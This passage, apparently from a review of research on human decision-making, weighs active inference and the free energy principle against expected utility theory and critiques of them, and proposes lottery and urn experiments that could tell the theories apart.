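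These results suggest that people do not have one fixed attitude to unknown probabilities. The results are not evidence for active inference, which uses a free energy that Gottwald and Braun distinguish from the one in this model.

It is also unclear how well such rules predict behaviour in general. Lam, Paskewitz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty*, asked 74 adults in Connecticut to price a ticket that won 30 dollars if a chip drawn from a bag of 100 was red. Between 5 and 100 of the chips were hidden. A plain regression on the numbers of red and hidden chips, with separate slopes for each person, predicted the prices better than two utility-based models with a parameter for ambiguity aversion. Zhang and colleagues and Grau-Moya and colleagues compared theories only with one another, so a similar regression might have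 predicted their data better than the best theory did.

In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) found that people stay with one option and explore others only when its value drops below a threshold, even in tasks that psychologists designed to study how people compare options. This casts doubt on an assumption that active inference shares with most of its rivals, that people compare the values of all their options.

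### The "utilitarian brain" critique

Some statements of the free energy principle treat value as nothing more than expectedness or information gain. *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, *Cortex*, 2023) argues that neither account can explain human decisions. Doctors want a routine cancer test to miss as few cancers as possible because a missed cancer does so much harm, even though cancer is the less expected result. People fight for political causes they expect to lose. Saying that they "expect" victory in some special sense would make the word too vague to test.

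Information gain does not explain people's choices any better. Someone who sees the outline of a large animal at night keeps away rather than going closer to find out whether it is a deer or a leopard. Gaining information and reducing error can also conflict. A new restaurant that may be great or terrible offers more information than a familiar one, but it also risks a larger error if the food disappoints. Hemmatian and colleagues say that the free energy principle does not determine which should matter more.

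The critique does not apply to models with a separate preference distribution, which is the form of active inference that the experiments test. An agent with such a distribution can prefer what it does not expect. Suppose its log preference for meeting a leopard is 10 nats lower than for staying clear, and it sees an animal that has an even chance of being a leopard. Going closer lowers the expected log preference by 5 nats, while identifying the animal gains at most 0.693 nats of information, so the agent keeps away. Expected free energy also determines the restaurant choice, by giving a nat of information the same weight as a nat of log preference, though people may not choose that way.

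Hemmatian and colleagues propose giving utility and information separate weights:

$$V(a) = w_U\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid a)\,U(y) - U_0\Big] - w_I\,D_{KL}\big[p(y\mid a)\,\|\,p(y)\big]$$

Here U<sub>0</sub> is the utility of leaving things as they are, and p(y) is what the agent expected before considering action a. Both weights can vary with the situation. If w<sub>I</sub> is zero, the agent maximises expected utility.

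The formula also covers the active inference model of the snack experiment. If a student initially considers all six snacks equally likely, an option with n snacks has a divergence of ln(6/n), which is 1.792 for one snack and 0.405 for four. The difference, ln 4, equals the entropy bonus. Estimating w<sub>I</sub> for each student would measure their taste for variety, and a negative weight could describe the students who avoided variety.

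Hemmatian and colleagues have not yet fitted the formula to data, and they suggest estimating the weights separately in each study. Unless someone can predict how the weights change between situations, the formula will fit too many patterns of choice after the fact. They make a similar criticism of a loose notion of expectation.

Proponents of active inference have answered the general charge that it explains behaviour no better than reward does. Da Costa and colleagues say researchers should settle the matter by comparing the hypotheses on data. Zhang and colleagues add that, by the complete class theorem, any behaviour can be described by some set of priors. But if the model can fit any behaviour given the right priors, its good fit to the apple game is weak evidence for it. Comparing the hypotheses on data is the better answer, provided the theories predict different choices before anyone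 fits the priors.

### Experiments that could separate the theories

An experimenter could test the entropy term with known probabilities by offering the same two prizes in every lottery and changing only the odds, which would keep the number of items on the screen the same. Suppose a participant prefers a chocolate bar to a biscuit by four to one, as the airline passenger preferred the window seat to the aisle. Like the passenger, an active inference agent should then prefer an 80:20 draw between the bar and the biscuit over getting the bar for certain, a preference that expected utility theory rules out. At a precision of 4, it would choose the draw 71 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an expected utility agent with the same utilities and precision.

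Someone who enjoys suspense might also choose the draw, so the experimenter should check the size of the effect with a third prize. If her favourite draw is 80:20 between the bar and the biscuit, and 75:25 between the biscuit and an apple, she prefers the bar to the biscuit by four to one and the biscuit to the apple by three to one. She must then prefer the bar to the apple by twelve to one, so her favourite draw between those two should be about 92:8, which there would be no reason to expect if she just liked suspense.

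An experiment could use the same numbers to test the exchange rate between utility and information. A four-to-one preference for the bar over the biscuit is a utility difference of ln 4 nats, and seeing how two covered fair coins have landed provides ln 4 nats of information. If she has no preference about the coins themselves, the information-gain form of expected free energy predicts that she will be indifferent between the bar alone and the biscuit with a look at both coins.

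When the probabilities are unknown, the experimenter has to rule out learning. Each urn should appear in only one bet. Half the participants should win on each colour, and each participant should know that a coin toss picked her colour, so that she has no reason to suspect the urn is stacked against it. In one condition, participants would never learn the result of any draw, and their winnings would be mixed with other payments so that they could not infer the results.

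| Choice | Expected utility | Active inference | Distrust of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prize for certain, or a draw at her preferred odds | Certain prize | Draw | Certain prize |
| Known or unknown urn, result never shown | Indifferent | Indifferent | Known urn |
| Known or unknown urn, result shown | Indifferent | Unknown urn | Known urn |

Recent studies already use parts of this design. In *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value* (2025), a study of opioid addiction, participants chose between 5 dollars for certain and a lottery. In some lotteries the chance of winning was stated as 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and in others it was 50 per cent but partly hidden from view. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (2026), a study of 56 participants, also fixed the hidden chance at 50 per cent.

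The stated chances in the addiction study would make it hard to tell the effect of entropy from that of curved utility. All its lotteries with known odds have an entropy of 0.562 or 0.693 nats, while the certain 5 dollars has zero, so an entropy bonus would look much like a general liking for gambles. A better test would include chances close to 0 and 100 per cent, where each percentage point changes the entropy most.
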